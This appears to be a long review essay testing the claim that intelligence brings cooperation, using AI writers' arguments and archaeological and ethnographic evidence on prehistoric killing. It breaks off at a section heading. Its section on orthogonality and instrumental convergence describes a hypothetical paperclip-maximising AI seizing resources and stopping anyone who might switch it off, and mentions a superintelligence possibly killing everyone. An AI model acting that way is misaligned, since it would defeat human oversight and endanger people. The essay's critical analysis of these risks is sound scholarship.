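# Human evolution as evidence on whether general intelligence tends toward cooperation

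## The claim that intelligence brings cooperation

Humans are the only generally intelligent species that scientists can study. General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of tasks and settings, including new ones. Humans are also unusually cooperative for mammals. They feed one another's children, share food with neighbours and trade with strangers. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that humans became cooperative as they became intelligent, and that machines of human or greater intelligence should therefore tend to cooperate too. The strongest version of this claim is *default cooperativeness*, the idea that a capable artificial agent would cooperate even if nobody had designed or trained it to. Much research on AI safety starts from the opposite expectation, that a very capable system would pursue its goals in ways that harm people unless its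 makers took care to prevent this.

The oldest fossils that researchers usually assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. The Holocene, the current warm period, began 11,700 years ago, and farming began about 11,000 years ago. Before farming, everyone lived on wild food, and many were probably nomadic hunter-gatherers, people who store little and move camp often. Farming, cities, states and writing all belong to the last 4 percent or so of the species' existence. Most brain growth happened earlier still, over several million years, in the ancestors of modern humans. Defenders of the claim have used the phrase "as they became intelligent" both for the millions of years in which brains grew and for the last few tens of thousands, in which knowledge accumulated but brains did not grow.

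### How its defenders state it

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall makes the argument most directly in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI* (2007). The section headed "Intelligence Is Good" argues that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term. Over a longer run, it says, honest agents do best by dealing with one another and leaving the cheats behind, and smarter agents are more likely to see this. The chapter supports this with a correlation between crime and low IQ, and with World Bank figures from 2006 on the sources of national wealth. In high-income countries, intangible capital (education, the worth of institutions, the rule of law) made up about $353,000 of the $439,000 of wealth per head. In low-income countries, it made up about $4,400 of $7,500. The figures give some reason to think that trustworthy institutions make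 countries richer, but they don't show whether intelligence built those institutions.

Hall also argues from history. Forty thousand years ago, people lived in tribes of a few hundred, almost constantly at war. Today, societies that span a continent live largely at peace within their borders. Genes have barely changed in that time, so Hall concludes that ideas made the difference: "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter". Hall uses "smarter" in an unusual sense, to mean what a civilisation has learned over many generations, including its ethics. A Stone Age infant raised today would presumably be as smart as anyone.

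Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, describes evolution as above all a story of simpler living things joining to make more complex ones, with human societies and now AI as its latest episodes. He makes this argument in *Evolutionary Transition*, the last chapter of *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). On this view, intelligence comes from many agents modelling one another, and fear of domination by machines looks like a leftover of primate life. Monkeys and apes of the same species rank themselves to settle who would win a fight without fighting, and the chapter suggests that such hierarchies may be only a "hack" for half-clever animals. An AI system doesn't compete for food or mates, so it has no obvious use for rank.

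Agüera y Arcas had made part of this case two years earlier with three Montreal academics, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). They argue that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species, and they expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, between humans and AI. But they expect it because AI depends on people for its power, chips and upkeep. Intelligence matters little to their argument, except that it lets the AI recognise this dependence. They also accept that a superintelligence might decide to kill everyone if the whole economy ran without human labour.

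A bolder version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) treats cooperation as an *attractor*, a state into which a complex system tends to settle from many starting points. It compares the exception to cancer, in which a cell loses communication with the rest of the body and works only to sustain itself. The essay limits its prediction to systems descended from today's large language models, arguing that these absorb human values along with human text. It acknowledges that experiments in which more intelligent artificial agents defect more often would count against its claim.

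The most guarded statement of the claim is in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social arrangements, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and that the next will come from mixed societies of people and AI agents. They also call for digital equivalents of courts and markets, and for AI systems that audit other AI systems, because human societies rely on institutions rather than individual virtue. There would be less need for such audits if capable agents could be expected to cooperate by default.

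### The argument in four premises

These writers differ in emphasis and sometimes in substance, but the inference from humans to machines takes four steps:

1. Humans are cooperative.
2. Intelligence made them cooperative.
3. The cause is general: intelligence would have the same effect in agents without a primate history.
4. Artificial agents will share it: the conditions under which the cause operates will hold for them too.

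The evidence on premise 1 consists of skeletons, ancient settlements and anthropologists' records of recent hunter-gatherers. A defender doesn't need the most peaceful reading of it, since Hall starts from near-constant war. But starting there creates a problem, because people forty thousand years ago had essentially modern genes and so, presumably, full general intelligence. If they fought all the time, general intelligence was not enough to make groups cooperate with each other, and something that came later must have led them to do so.

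The useful evidence on premise 2 comes from comparisons between species, the order of events in the fossil record, and studies of whether more intelligent people cooperate more. Agüera y Arcas in effect reverses the premise, with group life leading to intelligence. *Other Minds*, an earlier chapter of *What Is Intelligence?*, describes a kind of arms race in which individuals slightly better at predicting their companions leave more offspring, those offspring are harder for everyone else to predict, and brains grow as a result. The Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* reports a 2025 talk in which Agüera y Arcas similarly said that human brains grew once people had banded together. Because this is a feedback loop, intelligence could still have increased cooperation afterwards. But the loop needs group life to start, so a machine that never depended on a group might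 become intelligent without becoming cooperative.

Group life rewards rivalry as well. The psychologist Richard Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, describes an individual's success in a social group as a balance between cooperation and competition. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving* (2025), accept that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, has a Machiavellian side. They add that teaching, dividing labour and maintaining reputations rely on it. Both points are surely right, and this makes it difficult to claim that intelligence brings cooperation, because the same skill helps people both teach and swindle others.

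In support of premise 3, Hall cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's experiments, which matched simple strategies against each other in repeated games. They showed that agents that can recognise one another can prosper by cooperating, and that cooperation can then survive against cheats. However, the result depends on recognition and repeated meetings, and the winning strategies were not especially intelligent. The octopus is also an awkward case for the premise, because it is clever, mostly solitary and sometimes a cannibal. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges the problem and speculates that the animal's eight arms, each with much nervous tissue of its own, may amount to a small society. But if a single octopus can count as a society, it is hard to say what would count as an unsocial intelligence, and the claim that intelligence brings cooperation loses much of its content.

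Premise 4 depends on how engineers build AI systems and how those systems behave towards one another. Hall is the most pessimistic defender on this point. Hall thinks that corporate AIs will probably start out aggressive and selfish, that military ones will have other disturbing motives, and that very large differences in ability between AIs could cancel the evolutionary pressure to return favours. Hall hopes that builders will give their machines a conscience from the start, so that the machines begin nice and learn selfishness only if they must. Cooperation of this kind is designed in, so it doesn't count as default cooperativeness.

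Some research by Agüera y Arcas's group is more encouraging. It found that learning agents that model one another cooperate more than the selfish players of classical game theory, according to the announcement of the 2025 talk by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. *The Prospect of 'More Than Human' Intelligence*, Noema's commentary on the essay with Manyika, expresses the hope that future systems will be "friendly" because other models will have partly shaped them. Even if models were friendly to one another, that would not establish how they would treat people.

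### What counts as cooperation

Biologists commonly use "cooperation" to mean behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever the motive. Benevolence is concern for another's welfare for its own sake. A shopkeeper who gives correct change for fear of losing customers is cooperating without being benevolent. Benevolence can also fail to benefit anyone, as when a kind person gives bad advice.

The difference matters most where one party is much more capable than the other. There are vastly more chickens because farmers feed and shelter them, yet Agüera y Arcas remarks that nobody considers battery hens big winners. A relationship can increase a species' numbers and still be miserable for its members. Expecting "mutualism" between humans and AI is therefore weaker than expecting AI to treat people well.

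The central argument of *Attractor Basins* is that a superintelligence able to foresee all the consequences of its actions would refrain from wrecking the cooperative systems it depends on. The essay then concludes that such a system would tend toward benevolence. Dependence doesn't support that conclusion, because an agent that cooperates only out of need has no reason to continue once the need has gone.

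Cooperation within a group is also different from cooperation between groups. The warring tribes in Hall's history must have cooperated a good deal internally to fight at all. Anthropologists and economists use the term *parochial altruism* for costly help to one's own group combined with hostility to others. Intelligence could well have strengthened both. According to *Other Minds*, groups with slightly bigger brains and better social skills could grow larger and would tend to outcompete smaller-brained neighbours, which may be what happened to some of the extinct relatives of modern humans. Evidence that hunter-gatherers shared meat with their camp-mates shows cooperation only within a group. The inference to AI requires evidence of cooperation between groups, unless there is some reason to think that machines would count people as members of their own group.

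*Lethal violence* is the killing of members of one's own species. Researchers report it either as a share of all deaths or as killings per 100,000 people a year. The same share can correspond to different rates, because the rate also depends on how many people die each year. If 2 percent of deaths are killings, the rate is 60 per 100,000 where 3,000 of every 100,000 people die in a year, but 20 where only 1,000 do. *War*, a narrower category, is the killing of members of one group by a coalition from another, with or without weapons or armies.

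The rate at which people kill each other does not measure how much they cooperate. Leopards live alone and treat other leopards as intruders, so they seldom meet and have few chances to kill or help each other. Better cooperation can also raise a society's killing rate, because a raiding party needs planning, trust and a willingness to risk one's life for companions.

Even peaceable people may not always help one another. The linguist Daniel Everett lived with the Pirahã of the Amazon, who share resources readily, have no social hierarchy and reacted with horror when Everett spanked a child. But Everett also describes a woman in breech labour who screamed for a day within earshot of others. Nobody came, and the Pirahã stopped their Western guest from going to her. She and the baby died in the night. Agüera y Arcas, who retells the story, takes it to show that the Pirahã are both intensely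 communal and intensely self-reliant. One story about one people proves little about hunter-gatherers in general, but it is enough to show that gentleness and mutual aid can vary separately. A low count of injured skeletons would therefore settle only part of premise 1.

### The mirror image, and a case against both

Other writers draw the opposite lesson from humans. They argue that humans are the most intelligent animals but also violent and domineering, that they have subjugated or wiped out many other species, and that more intelligent machines will do the same to humans. An undated essay on the website Human Progress attributes a related worry, the "gorilla problem", to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Gorillas are stronger than humans yet live at their mercy, and humans could come to live at the mercy of AI. The gorilla problem is the more careful argument because it doesn't assume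 that humans are violent by nature, only that the more capable party decides what happens to the other.

Richards and colleagues criticize the cruder claim that more intelligent species "naturally" exterminate less intelligent ones. They say humans are the only example they know of. They also point to an opposite case in the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, when the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction. It killed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This shows that a species can destroy others without intelligence, but not that intelligence adds nothing to the danger. The one highly intelligent species on record has caused a great many extinctions.

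The Human Progress essay argues that we can't infer an entity's motives from its intelligence, because two equally smart entities can have quite different aims, or none. It attributes selfishness and aggression to natural selection, which rewards creatures for beating their rivals, and says AI systems didn't evolve this way. Its main example is dogs. They evolved too, but breeders chose which dogs reproduced and weeded out the ones that bit people, so most breeds are friendly. The essay says engineers, customers and regulators now select AI systems much as breeders selected dogs.

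The same essay reports an objection to this from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that companies and armed forces compete and the AI systems that serve them best spread, which amounts to natural selection. The essay replies that people still decide which systems to develop and release. That may be a fair description of who is in charge, but it makes the friendliness of AI depend on people staying in charge and on what they select for. The essay acknowledges this when it mentions fighting breeds such as pit bulls and discusses a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds soldiers by letting millions of robots battle for control of a factory.

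The argument from natural selection weakens the hope that intelligence brings cooperation as much as the fear that it brings aggression. If human aggression came from selection and not from intelligence, the same is probably true of human kindness, and a machine that did not evolve that way would inherit neither. Human Progress and Richards et al. both conclude that people need not fear AI on evolutionary grounds, but they disagree about what evolution usually produces. Human Progress holds that natural selection leads to cutthroat competition by default, with altruism appearing under special conditions such as kinship. Richards et al. consider that a misrepresentation and think cooperation is a very likely result.

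### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The argument that worries many AI safety researchers doesn't depend on any view of human nature. It begins with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this thesis at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the further claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival, resources and freedom from interference. Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without ill will towards anyone, it would seek factories, metal and money, and try to stop anyone who might switch it off, because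 all of these would help it make paperclips.

Two defenders of the hopeful claim partly agree with this reasoning. Hall observes that any goal implies a kind of self-interest, because unless two agents want exactly the same thing, each can better achieve its own goal by controlling a resource that both could use. Agüera y Arcas grants that if intelligence were the relentless maximisation of some measurable quantity, people who expect AI to cause human extinction would have good reason to worry. *Evolutionary Transition* answers that nothing alive works that way. An animal has to balance hunger, rest and danger, and too much of any good thing will eventually kill it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how closely capable artificial agents will resemble maximisers.

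## What skeletons and archaeological sites show about prehistoric killing

Most of what archaeologists know about prehistoric killing comes from bones less than 14,000 years old. They have very few skeletons from forty thousand years ago, when Hall's history of human cooperation begins with tribes almost constantly at war. A fair guess from the later bones is that violence caused between 2 and 6 percent of deaths before farming, and a larger share once people began to farm. The share before farming also seems to have differed greatly from place to place, and those differences are better established than the average.

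### From wounds to a death rate

Archaeologists who find a broken skull first have to work out when it broke, because only *perimortem* injuries, those from around the time of death, can count towards a killing rate. A fracture with smoothed edges or new bone around it had begun to heal, so the person survived the injury. A perimortem fracture shows no healing, but the bone broke the way fresh bone does. In *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast*, Standen, Santoro and colleagues (2023) looked for bevelled edges, cracks radiating from the point of impact and splinters still hinged in place. They also checked that the broken surface was the same colour as the rest of the bone, since a recent break usually looks different.

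Assaults are often hard to tell from accidents. Hunters sometimes shoot each other by mistake, so a stone point lodged in a vertebra could come from either, and the bones can't show which. Archaeologists read a break in the shaft of the ulna, a forearm bone, as a "parry fracture" from an arm raised against a blow, but a bad fall can break the same bone. Sometimes the shape of the wound helps. Mole, Sealy and colleagues (2024), in *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*, describe three children's skulls from a fifteenth-century burial in South Africa. The skulls have holes that fit a blade at least 110 millimetres long and 50 wide but only 2 millimetres thick at the edges, and a fall doesn't leave holes of that shape.

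Repeated blows are good evidence of intent. *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene* reports two fractures on the forehead of a skull about 430,000 years old from Sima de los Huesos in Spain. The fractures have nearly the same shape and size but came from different angles, as if someone had struck twice with the same object, and either blow would probably have been fatal. The victim belonged to a population related to the Neanderthals, so killing is older than *Homo sapiens*, but a single skull can't show how common it was.

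Many killings leave no mark on bone. The archaeologist George Milner studied nineteenth-century arrow wounds and found that only about a third had damaged bone. Soil, animals and careless excavation destroy some of the marks that are left. Burial customs can distort the count in either direction, because survivors may leave the victims of a raid where they fell, or may give them special graves that archaeologists are more likely to find.

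Thomson and Halstead, in *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, tried to correct for these losses. Neither is an archaeologist, and they warn that much of their method is guesswork, but they explain each step. They started with 13,732 skeletons of people who lived before farming or without it, of which 265, or 1.9 percent, had signs of a violent death. They guessed that 20 percent of killings left no mark on bone and that poor preservation had erased the evidence of 30 percent of the rest, so 56 percent of killings (0.8 × 0.7) would be visible today. Dividing 1.9 percent by 0.56 gives a corrected estimate that killings made up 3.4 percent of all deaths.

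Thomson and Halstead converted that share into a yearly rate using the overall death rate among recent hunter-gatherers, 3,001 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that death rate, 3.4 percent of deaths is about 102 killings per 100,000 people a year. The table gives the same calculation for the lowest and highest losses they thought plausible.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings that never marked bone | 10% | 20% | 30% |
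| Marked victims lost to poor preservation | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Corrected share of all deaths | 2.4% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Killings per 100,000 people a year | 72 | 102 | 165 |

The borrowed death rate is uncertain. In a population of stable size, 3,001 deaths per 100,000 people a year implies a life expectancy at birth of about 33 years. If prehistoric people lived to 25 on average, the same 3.4 percent of deaths would mean 136 killings per 100,000 people a year.

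The guess of 20 percent may be too low. About a fifth of the Chilean bodies that Standen and colleagues examined still had some soft tissue. They found three fatal wounds from the oldest period, two of which had damaged only flesh. One of those two men had a complete harpoon head inside his chest, and if only his bones had survived, an excavator might have taken it for a grave offering. Three cases are far too few to set a correction.

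Thomson and Halstead defend their figure partly with Talheim, a mass grave of early farmers in Germany, where they say all 34 victims had fatal injuries. But Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, say that some of the people in that grave had no visible injuries. They also estimate that about half of wounds to the body leave no trace on the skeleton. The share of victims without a trace should be smaller, since many people suffered several wounds and one mark is enough to identify them. Still, if half of all killings left no mark and half of the marked victims were also lost, the corrected share for the same 265 skeletons would be 7.7 percent, or about 230 killings per 100,000 people a year.

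### Jebel Sahaba, Nataruk and a cut jaw

The oldest site with clear evidence of killing on a substantial scale is Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile Valley in what is now Sudan. It is at least 13,400 years old and may be several thousand years older. Fred Wendorf excavated it in the 1960s and found stone points and flakes among the bones, where the flesh had been. Wendorf and a colleague described twenty injured people, and other writers later cited the site as the first known case of organised warfare. One suggestion was that the dead had all died in a single attack.

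Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, re-examined the bones with microscopes and found 106 injuries that earlier researchers had missed. This brought the number of people with injuries or other lesions to 41 out of 61. Sixteen people, or 26 percent, had unhealed wounds from around the time of death. About a quarter of the injured had both healed and unhealed wounds, so they had probably survived one attack before a later one. The ages of the dead also don't fit a single massacre. Teenagers seldom die of other causes, so an attack that killed everyone would leave unusually many teenagers among the dead, and the site doesn't show this.

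The team concluded that neighbouring groups had repeatedly raided or ambushed this community, perhaps competing for the few habitable stretches of a river that had begun to flood violently. They rejected a single "warfare event" as the explanation, though repeated raids by one group on another are also war.

The estimated share of these people who died by violence depends on what counts as evidence. Counting only those with unhealed wounds on bone gives 26 percent. Adding everyone who had stone weapon parts within the area the body had occupied gives 54 percent, and adding people who shared a grave with a victim gives about 64 percent. One child of about five had no marks on the bones but lay beside a four-year-old with projectile wounds to the skull and thigh. Thomson and Halstead used a figure of 41 percent (24 of 59) from an earlier compilation.

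Jebel Sahaba may also have been a special burial place for people who died violently, in which case none of these figures would describe the wider population. Crevecoeur and colleagues think this is less likely, because parry fractures were about as common at nearby Wadi Halfa. But only 22 percent of the people at Wadi Halfa had any injuries, against 62 percent at Jebel Sahaba, so I would not rely on the parry fracture comparison.

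In 2016, Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a band of hunter-gatherers had been massacred about 10,000 years ago at Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya. They had found the remains of 27 people and reported fatal injuries on ten of the 12 that were complete enough to examine. Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues objected in the same journal that pressure from the ground could have broken several of the skulls after death, and that the bodies might be ordinary burials from different times. The original team replied and stood by its interpretation. Crevecoeur and colleagues mention the dispute and note that Nataruk, unlike Jebel Sahaba, had no healed injuries among the adults, no wounds on the children and no clear pattern of deliberate burial. The dispute matters because Thomson and Halstead call Nataruk the only readily identifiable massacre among their 13,732 skeletons.

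The most recent finding concerns much older remains. Pantoja-Pérez, Martín-Francés and colleagues (2026), in *A taphonomic reassessment of Qafzeh 25*, scanned the remains of an early modern human from Qafzeh Cave in Israel, between 92,000 and 145,000 years old, and found a straight cut in the jaw from a sharp object. Archaeology's *Jaw Wound in 90,000-Year-Old Fossil Points to Violence Among Modern Humans* (2026) reports that the bone had started to heal and that the researchers think violence is more likely than an accident. According to Smithsonian Magazine, this is partly because the cut is on the left, where blows in a face-to-face fight tend to land because most people are right-handed. This is modest evidence, since an accidental wound would also be on the left about half the time. Even if it was an assault, the victim survived, so the find does not add to the count of killings.

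### Ten thousand years on one coast

The Chilean burials avoid some of these problems because they come from a single stretch of coast, near Arica, where people lived by fishing, hunting and gathering for ten thousand years. Standen and colleagues examined 288 adults from three periods. During the Archaic (10,000 to 4,000 years ago) the fishers had the coast to themselves. In the Formative (3,000 to 1,500 years ago) farmers settled in the nearby valleys. By the Late Intermediate (about 1,000 to 550 years ago) the fishers had formed small chiefdoms.

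| Period | Adults | Any violent injury | Fatal injury | Fatal cases among the injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic | 136 | 25% | 2% | 9% |
| Formative | 82 | 21% | 7% | 35% |
| Late Intermediate | 70 | 14% | 6% | 40% |

Standen and colleagues conclude that the amount of violence stayed about the same but that it became deadlier. There were only three, six and four fatal cases, so the rise could partly be due to chance. But the type of injury also changed. From the Formative onwards, some victims had crushed faces and shattered skulls, probably from maces, which the farmers in the valleys are known to have owned.

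The team also measured strontium isotopes, which vary with the source of a person's food, in 108 people. About 95 percent had the signature of a diet from the sea, and the team infers that the fighting was between local groups. The isotopes don't establish this, because they show where the people in the graves had lived, and a local person killed by a raider from far inland would have the same signature as one killed by a neighbour.

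### Weapons, walls and pictures

Most weapons from before farming also had other uses. Harpoons, spears and bows were all used for hunting, and almost half of the weapon parts at Jebel Sahaba were plain stone flakes that archaeologists would have overlooked anywhere else. The absence of swords or maces from early sites is therefore weak evidence that people lived peacefully.

Walls and ditches are also ambiguous evidence of violence. Fibiger and colleagues report that archaeologists have interpreted the great enclosures of Neolithic Scandinavia as religious sites, cattle pens or forts. A ditch full of arrowheads beside people with arrow wounds is stronger evidence, and seven defended sites in Britain have both wounded dead and signs of attack. A lack of defences is only weak evidence of peace, because the Chilean fishers injured and killed one another for ten thousand years without, as far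 as anyone can tell, fortifying any settlement.

Pictures of fighting are rare before farming. Thomson and Halstead know of no undisputed image of people attacking people in the Ice Age rock art of Europe, and they note that small societies with frequent wars often celebrate them in art. This is weak evidence for a more peaceful past. But the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson, in *War Before History* (2008), cautions that rock art is hard to interpret and hard to date to within a few thousand years. One scene from eastern Spain looks to some people like a flanking manoeuvre and to others like a ritual. In northern Chile, Standen and colleagues counted 12 motifs suggesting conflict from the Formative period and 192 from the Late Intermediate. The share of injured people fell from 21 to 14 percent over the same time, so people probably did not draw more conflict because more of them were being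 wounded.

### Why the large surveys disagree

The best-known estimate is that violence caused 15 percent of prehistoric deaths. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) reached it by averaging the rates at 21 archaeological sites. Pinker took the data from the economist Samuel Bowles and from Lawrence Keeley, whose *War Before Civilization* (1996) had argued that archaeologists were ignoring widespread and deadly prehistoric warfare.

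Thomson and Halstead think 15 percent is much too high for people before farming. All 21 sites are multiple burials, which makes massacres more likely to appear among them. Only three date from the Palaeolithic, the Old Stone Age, which ended 11,700 years ago. The most violent, Crow Creek in South Dakota, is the site of a massacre of farmers. Pinker's average counts only visible injuries, so the comparable figure is their uncorrected 1.9 percent rather than their corrected 3.4 percent, which makes the gap wider.

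Pinker's book set out to compare societies with and without states, so farmers without states belong in it. Other people turned the result into a figure for all of prehistory. Pinker reviewed Thomson and Halstead's study and disagreed with some of its conclusions, but predicted that it would become the standard reference.

In 2013, Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli reached almost the opposite result from Pinker's. They surveyed more than 2,900 skeletons older than 10,000 years, from over 400 sites. Outside Jebel Sahaba, only four showed signs of violence, or about one in a thousand. But Thomson and Halstead's data contain only 857 people from the Palaeolithic, so Haas and Piscitelli's count, which is more than three times as large, probably includes many people known from a few fragments. The absence of wounds on a few fragments is weak evidence that a person died peacefully.

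Thomson and Halstead's data come from a 2016 compilation by José María Gómez and colleagues, and their results depend on how they sorted it. Of the 34 Palaeolithic victims, 25 come from two cemeteries at Jebel Sahaba. Without those cemeteries, the share of Palaeolithic skeletons with fatal injuries drops from 4 percent to 1.2 percent. Thomson and Halstead moved 1,559 skeletons from Japan's Jōmon culture from the farming group to the pre-farming group. The Jōmon lived in settled communities but hunted and gathered their food. They were unusually peaceful, with fatal injuries on 23 of 2,582 skeletons, so the move lowered the pre-farming average.

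The political scientist Hugo Meijer's *The Origins of War* (2024) tests two views by going through the evidence region by region instead of averaging it. The *deep-roots* view is that humans inherited war from an ancestor they shared with chimpanzees, and the *shallow-roots* view is that war appeared only with settled, crowded and unequal societies around the time of the first farms. Meijer finds partial support for each. Killing is very old, but relations between groups of hunter-gatherers ranged from peaceful cooperation to open conflict and changed over time. Glowacki's *The controversial origins of war and peace* (2024) also finds some support for both views.

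### Killing among early farmers

Thomson and Halstead found signs of violent death on 5.2 percent of 12,477 skeletons from early farming societies, compared with 1.9 percent of pre-farming skeletons. Their corrections raise these shares to 9.2 and 3.4 percent. Better preservation of the farmers' skeletons can't explain the gap, because the pre-farming skeletons from the last 11,700 years are on average slightly younger.

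The result also depends on how the sites are classified. Three sites of the Basketmaker people, in the American Southwest, account for 123 of the farmers' 646 victims. The Basketmakers took up maize gradually, and Thomson and Halstead counted them as farmers because the people at these sites already depended on it heavily. Counting them as non-farmers would make the shares 4.3 percent for farmers and 2.8 percent for non-farmers. The farmers' share would still be higher, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.7.

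Much of the increase comes from massacres. Eight probable or possible massacre sites, including Talheim, account for 268 of the 646 victims among the farmers. *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave* describes another, at Halberstadt in Germany, where attackers killed a group of outsiders, almost all of them adult men, with blows to the back of the head. The killings look like an execution of captives. When the victims from the eight sites are excluded, about 3 percent of the farmers' skeletons still have fatal injuries, which is above the pre-farming figure.

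Fibiger and colleagues compiled data on injuries in 2,363 skulls from six regions of Europe. They used skulls because Neolithic tombs often held the mixed bones of many people, and skulls are the easiest parts to count.

| Region | Skulls | Healed injury | Unhealed injury | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 456 | 7.2% | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| Denmark | 261 | 12.6% | 4.6% | 16.9% |
| France | 687 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
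| Germany | 634 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Northern Spain | 208 | 11.5% | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| Sweden | 117 | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.4% |

About one in ten of the early farmers' skulls has an injury. Fibiger and colleagues could only roughly estimate the share for earlier hunter-gatherers. The archaeologist Virginia Estabrook had listed 46 skull injuries from Mesolithic Europe, the last period before farming, and another researcher put the total sample at about 2,000 people, which gives a rate of 2.3 percent. Nobody knows how many of those 2,000 still had a skull to examine, so the true rate must be higher. Fibiger and colleagues still believe that violence increased, and the fourfold gap leaves some room for error.

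Later work may raise the farmers' figures further. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe* re-examined the remains of 338 people from a Spanish rock shelter, San Juan ante Portam Latinam, and found 154 injuries, half of them previously unreported. Ten percent of the people had unhealed wounds, far above the table's 0.5 percent for northern Spain, a figure based only on skulls.

Farming itself may not have caused the increase in violence. Around 3200 BC, some people on the coasts and islands of Scandinavia went back to living largely from the sea and from hunting. On the Swedish island of Gotland, 12 of 116 adults from this culture had skull injuries, about the same share as among Swedish farmers, though only one of the injuries was fatal. Fibiger and colleagues point to territory, stored surpluses, larger groups and inequality as likely causes of the wider increase. But the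 Jōmon were peaceful even though they too were settled and had a complex society, so settlement and social complexity do not always lead to more violence.

### Whether missing evidence of war means there was none

Only 154 of Thomson and Halstead's 13,732 skeletons are definitely older than 14,000 years, although about 95 percent of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed came before then. Only 30 are older than about 45,000 years, and 29 of those come from two sites in Israel. The data include only one Palaeolithic site in sub-Saharan Africa, where people have lived longest. Central California accounts for 52 percent of all the skeletons.

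Two of the 154 early skeletons have signs of a violent death. With Thomson and Halstead's corrections for the worse preservation of older bones, one would expect about two victims if these people killed each other as often as later hunter-gatherers did, about six if they killed as often as early farmers, and 16 or 17 at Pinker's 15 percent. If six were expected, chance alone would produce two or fewer a little less than one time in ten. The early skeletons are therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates but weak evidence against a farmer's level of violence, and they cannot show that the Ice Age was more peaceful than the millennia after it. Even these conclusions are less certain than the calculation implies, because it treats the 154 as a random sample, which they are not.

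War is harder to detect than killing. One person with a spear wound could be the victim of a raid, a quarrel or a hunting accident. Archaeologists usually need several bodies in one place to recognise a raid, and nearly all the sites older than 14,000 years hold one person or a few. Large cemeteries become common only when people begin to settle in one place, so evidence of war would appear at about that time whether or not war began then. Ferguson argues that there was a time before war, but reports that most archaeologists agree only that evidence of war is lacking for many early peoples. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* observes that part of the disagreement is over what counts as war.

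A better argument for a less deadly early period comes from Estabrook, who compared how severe injuries were instead of how common they were. This partly avoids the problem of missing bones. In Europe, the share of injuries that had contributed to death rose from 9 percent in the Middle Palaeolithic (about 300,000 to 50,000 years ago) to 19 percent in the Upper Palaeolithic and 48 percent in the Mesolithic. The Chilean coast had a similar rise much later, from 9 to 40 percent of injured people. But on a badly preserved skull, a fresh break is easier to mistake for later damage than a healed one, so poor preservation could explain some of this trend.

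An absence of wounds is stronger evidence that killing was rare when archaeologists have many skeletons from one place. At Muge in Portugal, none of 308 Mesolithic skeletons has signs of a violent death. The Jōmon record covers about nine thousand years and shows very little killing. The people of Jebel Sahaba suffered repeated raids, but they were presumably just as intelligent, so differences in intelligence are unlikely to explain the contrast. Hall's picture of near-constant war fits Jebel Sahaba but not Muge or the Jōmon.

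## What recent hunter-gatherers show about violence and peace

Researchers can seldom tell from bones who killed someone or why, and they can't tell whether groups made a truce. Anthropologists who lived with hunter-gatherers in the last two centuries could ask about killings and truces. Their records suggest that most of these peoples fought their neighbours at least occasionally and killed one another more often than people do in most countries today. They also describe neighbouring camps hunting together, trading and intermarrying. Killing rates varied about fiftyfold between peoples, so conclusions about how violent hunter-gatherers were depend heavily on which peoples a researcher counts.

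### Why the comparison is weak

Researchers use recent foragers as stand-ins for prehistoric people because recent foragers are the only people anyone has observed living without farming. Most nomadic foragers have no chiefs, share food widely and change camps freely. They live this way in deserts, forests and the Arctic, which gives some reason to think earlier foragers did too.

But recent foragers also differ from prehistoric ones in ways that could affect violence. Thomson and Halstead's *Violence Before Agriculture* lists many of these differences. Farmers have taken most of the good land, so recent foragers live mainly on poorer land. Many of the large animals that earlier people hunted have died out. Recent foragers usually have bows and arrows, which appeared late in prehistory. The climate has been warmer and steadier over the last 11,700 years than before.

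Contact with farmers and states is a bigger problem because it can either increase or reduce violence. The Semang of Malaya, known for being peaceful, seem to have lost their home territory to stronger neighbours and survived by fleeing. Their peacefulness is weak evidence of how foragers treat their equals. On the Andaman Islands, the British hanged a man for murder, and the anthropologist who studied the islanders heard of no murders after that. The Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, however, shrank from about 3,000 people to 400 around the time when observers recorded their killings, and a collapse on that scale could easily lead to more killing. People without writing enter the record only when literate outsiders reach them, and the outsiders change how they behave. *Proving communal warfare among hunter-gatherers* (2015) calls this the "contact paradox".

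### How the choice of societies changes the answer

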